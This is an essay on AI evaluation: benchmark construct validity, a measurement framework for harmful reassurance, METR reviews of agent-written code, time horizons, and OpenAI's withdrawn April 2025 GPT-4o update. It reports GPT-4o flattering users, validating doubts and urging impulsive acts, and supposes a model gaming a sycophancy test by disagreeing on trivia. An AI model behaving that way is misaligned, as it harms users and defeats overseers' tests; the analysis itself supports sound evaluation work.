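Before releasing a new version of a general-purpose model, companies usually test it on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People who build benchmarks don't need the FDA's permission, a predicate or an insurer willing to pay. If they also prefer tasks with an answer key, medical regulation can't be the only reason for that preference.

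They do lean that way. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. (Bean also led the study of British adults who asked chatbots about symptoms.) The team started with 46,114 papers, cut them to 522 with a keyword search and a language model, and had 29 experts go through the rest. The benchmarks scored answers like this:

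| Scoring method | Used at least partly | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Match with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Grading by a language model | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Ratings by people | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Exact matching works well for scoring arithmetic, but a benchmark's name can suggest a broader ability than its tasks can show. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles awkward ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

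Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) often used contested definitions because they measure qualities such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

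The review's own labels are somewhat unreliable. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time, so a figure like 47.8% is less certain than it looks. The review also stops in 2024, before HealthBench and its rubrics. It covers only published benchmarks, so, like the FDA's list, it can't show what people considered building and then dropped.

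### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long faced. Nobody can observe democracy or media bias directly, so political scientists define the term for a particular study before deciding how to measure it. In the paper's view, machine-learning researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a dataset and a scoring rule.

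They apply their four-level framework to text that demeans social groups, but it works just as well for harmful reassurance, the fault that would worry us most in the chest-pain chatbot.

The *background concept* is everything people might mean by the phrase. It includes telling someone with a heart attack that they have indigestion, repeatedly reassuring an anxious person that a mole is harmless, and agreeing that a user who feels better can stop taking their tablets.

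The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition tied to things an observer could see. For example, a reply might count as harmfully reassuring if it suggests waiting is safe when the conversation so far gives no good reason to think so. The tester then picks indicators, such as naming a harmless cause before asking about warning signs, advising the user to wait without saying what should change the plan, or dropping an earlier warning because the user objected. The definition also has to include a rule for combining the indicators, such as whether one is enough or they add up.

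Wallach and colleagues want a separate step for agreeing on definitions, before anyone chooses a grader or collects conversations, so that patients, nurses and other outsiders can contribute. Few of these people could critique scoring software, but they can debate a definition in plain words. In the paper's example, people with disabilities might point out that calling someone "inspirational" can be demeaning, which a list of slurs would miss.

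The *measurement instruments* come next: the instructions for graders, the people or model doing the grading, and the procedure for adding up their marks. Applying these to a sample of replies gives the *measurements*.

The choice of sample can matter as much as the choice of grader. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations about symptoms. In 950 of them, the chatbot replies twice, and 2% of its replies are harmfully reassuring. In the other 50, it replies 40 times, and the rate is 12% because the user keeps pushing for comfort. A tester who picks conversations at random and grades one random reply from each would expect a rate of 2.5%. A tester who picks at random from all 3,900 replies would expect 7.1%. Both numbers are correct, and a company could publish either as "the rate of harmful reassurance".

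Wallach and colleagues then list seven ways to check whether a measure is valid. Applied to this example, they look roughly like this:

| Type of validity | What to ask about the reassurance score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do doctors and patients find the definition reasonable? |
| Content | Does it cover reassurance by omission, such as never mentioning an ambulance? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with another measure that has already held up? |
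| Discriminant | Does it differ from a score for plain friendliness? |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm something already known, such as which of two versions is worse? |
| Predictive | Do people who get high-scoring replies wait longer before seeking care? |
| Consequential | What happens once companies start training models to lower it? |

A score that failed the discriminant check might mostly track friendliness. A company could then improve its result by making the chatbot curt, without making people with chest pain any safer.

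The predictive check is expensive because it means following people over time, but a company wouldn't have to repeat it for every release. If one large study established that replies with a high reassurance score lead people to delay care, testers could use the score on later versions for a while, much as doctors use blood pressure as a stand-in for stroke risk. The score could stop predicting delays if a new version reassured people in a way the definition didn't cover, so someone would have to recheck it from time to time.

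*Position* is an argument and includes no experiment showing that teams build better tests with the framework than without it. Wallach and colleagues also concede that nobody can say definitively when a measure is valid enough, only that the standard should rise with the stakes. They warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for humans, such as competency tests. That warning fairly applies to the FDA's proposal to model its assessments on the training of doctors.

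### Code that passes its tests

A computer can run tests on code and a person can read it, so software allows a direct comparison between an easy score and a fuller judgment of the same work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports one such comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours.

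The agent's code passed all of the developers' automatic tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and found none that a project could accept without substantial extra work.

Only four of those 15 had passed the automatic tests, so the most striking comparison rests on very few cases. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each one. Each was a useful head start on a job of more than an hour, but was far from finished.

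METR reviewed the submissions itself instead of asking the projects' developers, and with 15 submissions the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 20%. The two projects also have unusually strict standards. In March, METR (2026) revisited the question with newer models and asked people who maintain such projects to judge the submissions. According to the trade site LeadDev, these maintainers would have rejected between half and two thirds of the submissions, depending on the model, that passed the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

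METR notes that the models had one attempt each, while human developers usually get comments and try again, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the faults. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. But a buyer who read the pass rate as the share of work an agent could finish would have been badly misled.

Automatic scores also affect what models learn. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and the reward is easiest to compute when a program can check the answer. So the preference for checkable tasks can make models better at those tasks, as well as giving us more information about their performance. By contrast, a regulator's preference for answer keys can keep a chatbot off the market, but it doesn't make the chatbot worse at talking to patients.

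### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

The latest evidence suggests that training can improve models even on tasks where a program can't check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest results on *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

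Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

The same article reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The bar was presumably set lower than that, so reaching it is a modest achievement. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So they are weaker at judgment than at coding, but they are improving at both, which is hard to reconcile with the view that progress will stop at tasks without answer keys.

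However, nobody has a doubling time for the judgment tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Medicine could face the same problem. A chatbot could become much better at handling a message about chest pain while its makers struggled to measure the improvement.

Even time horizons should be compared with care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so a chart can show steady growth when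 the underlying ability grew unevenly.

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may also be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Differences in how the companies choose and time their tasks could explain some of that gap, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But when METR had people read the code, it also found that benchmarks overstated performance.

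### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well in testing, then withdrew it within days because of its *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

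OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and their reactions were compared with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones.

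OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with each new model, which it informally called "vibe checks". Some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Because its release process had no test for sycophancy, OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against the testers' vague unease, and it followed the metrics.

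The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Afterwards, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on proxy measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial to provide feedback, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain more fully what each update changes.

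This is the company's own account, and it gives no scores, approval rates or count of people harmed. It doesn't show that expert impressions beat data in general, since testers form hunches easily and we only hear about the ones that turn out to be right. Still, the A/B test was misleading here. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check it, so any tendency to please people at their own expense would count as success both times.

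An A/B test would struggle to detect rare harm even if nobody had trained on its results. Suppose a more flattering update seriously harms one user in 5,000 by encouraging a reckless decision, while the old version harmed one in 20,000. In a test with 10,000 users on each version, the company should expect two cases with the update and 0.5 with the old version, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Across 500 million users, the update would seriously harm 75,000 more people. The same test would easily detect a rise in approval from 75% to 80%.

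### Why some harms have no label

A radiologist can mark a blocked artery because the blockage is there in the scan. With flattery or emotional reliance, there may be nothing in a reply that a careful reader could mark as wrong. There are several reasons for this, and they call for different measures:

| Why a label fails | A workable measure | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The harm builds up over weeks | Assign people to different versions and survey them for months | People drop out, and the model changes before the study ends |
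| It depends on who is asking | Test the same reply with different users and histories | Simulated users behave unlike real ones |
| People disagree about whether it is a harm | Report several scores, one for each view of what is good | No single result to pass or fail |
| It shows only across many users | Release the model to regions in random order and compare them | Few regions, and people talk across borders |

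Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every evening because they are lonely. On any one night, the replies are kind and the person sleeps better. If they stop phoning their sister after six weeks, no grader could trace the change to a particular message, and perhaps no single message caused it. Researchers could still detect the effect by randomly assigning people to a warmer or plainer version of the chatbot and asking them each week how lonely they feel and how often they see friends.

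A large company could run such a study. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Dropout is a harder problem, because if the people who become most isolated also stop answering surveys, the warmer version will look safer than it is.

Other harms depend on the user's situation. "Trust yourself, you don't need their permission" could help a person leaving a controlling partner and endanger one who has just stopped taking medication for mania. A grader who sees only the reply can't score it. Giving the grader the person's history helps, but a real user may not have told the chatbot about the medication. Simulated users would be a cheap way to test many histories, but they were a poor substitute for real people in the British symptom study.

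More data won't settle disagreements about value. Some people would regard the nightly conversations as a comfort that the person is entitled to choose, and others as a poor substitute for company. A tester could ask users months later whether they are glad they spent the time, which respects their judgment more than asking for a thumbs-up in the moment. But someone who has come to depend on the chatbot may well say yes. Wallach and colleagues would have the tester state which view the measure is based on, so that critics can at least object to that view.

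Harms that appear only in the aggregate are the hardest to capture with labels. If a chatbot gives millions of people the same sensible advice about which symptoms need urgent care, each reply may be acceptable while emergency rooms fill up. A study could look for such harms by introducing the chatbot to different groups in random order, as the stroke centres did with their alert software. But a national chatbot has no natural unit like a hospital to randomise, and people in a neighbouring region that is still waiting for the chatbot could open the same app.

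### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is unusual in naming a harm of this kind. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies that sign the voluntary code agree to assess and reduce these risks. Three METR staff members summarised the code in January 2026, along with California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers.

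Cyberattacks are by far the easiest harm on that list to score, because a piece of attack code either gets into a test system or doesn't. Evaluators have to define manipulation before they can score it. A provider could measure how far a model shifts strangers' opinions in a single conversation and report a clean number. That number would be relevant to political propaganda, but it would be little help in assessing a chatbot that agrees with the same lonely person every night for a month.

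"Manipulation" may not cover the GPT-4o episode. The word suggests somebody steering people towards a goal, whereas OpenAI describes a side effect of rewarding replies that users liked. A provider that reads the term narrowly could assess manipulation conscientiously and still have no test for sycophancy, as OpenAI had none in April 2025.

### Better proxies or limits on use

Some people make a reasonable case that better proxies will solve most of this. They think an untestable harm is usually one that nobody has defined carefully yet. OpenAI, for example, added sycophancy to its release tests only after the behavior had caused trouble. Rubrics and model graders make it practical to test for faults that exact matching can't capture. METR's results suggest that models are also improving at some of the hard-to-score work, so they may become better graders.

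The objection is that the test for sycophancy was written only after the harm occurred, and the next problem will take a different form. Companies also train on what they measure, and a model trained to score well on a sycophancy test might learn to disagree politely about small things while going along with users on large ones. OpenAI itself concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that some problems only become visible in real use.

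Those who draw the stronger conclusion want other protections wherever no valid test exists. One is to restrict what the product may be used for. UpDoc does this by leaving the treatment plan to a clinician, which works well for insulin. Restricting a general chatbot this way would mean refusing many conversations that help people, some of whom have nobody else to ask late at night.

The April 2025 case supports monitoring, since the company noticed the fault within about three days of starting the rollout. But the change was sudden, and people used the product daily. If the model had become slightly more agreeable with each of ten updates, users would have had no obvious change to complain about.

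Legal liability is attractive because nobody has to define the harm in advance. A court can examine one person's conversations and decide whether the company was careless. Chat logs make this easier than it would be for a conversation in a consulting room. But courts are better suited to a death than to 100,000 people each becoming a little more isolated, because each of them would have little reason to sue and little chance of proving the cause.

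A cheaper option, between testing and monitoring, would be for a company to leave a random 1% of its users on the old version for several months after each update. With 500 million users, that would be five million people. Using the rates in the earlier example, we would expect about 250 serious harms in that group and 1,000 among the same number of people on the new version. The comparison would be fair without anyone labelling replies. It would still depend on someone recording the harms, most of which happen outside the chat, and on the company letting outsiders choose what to count.
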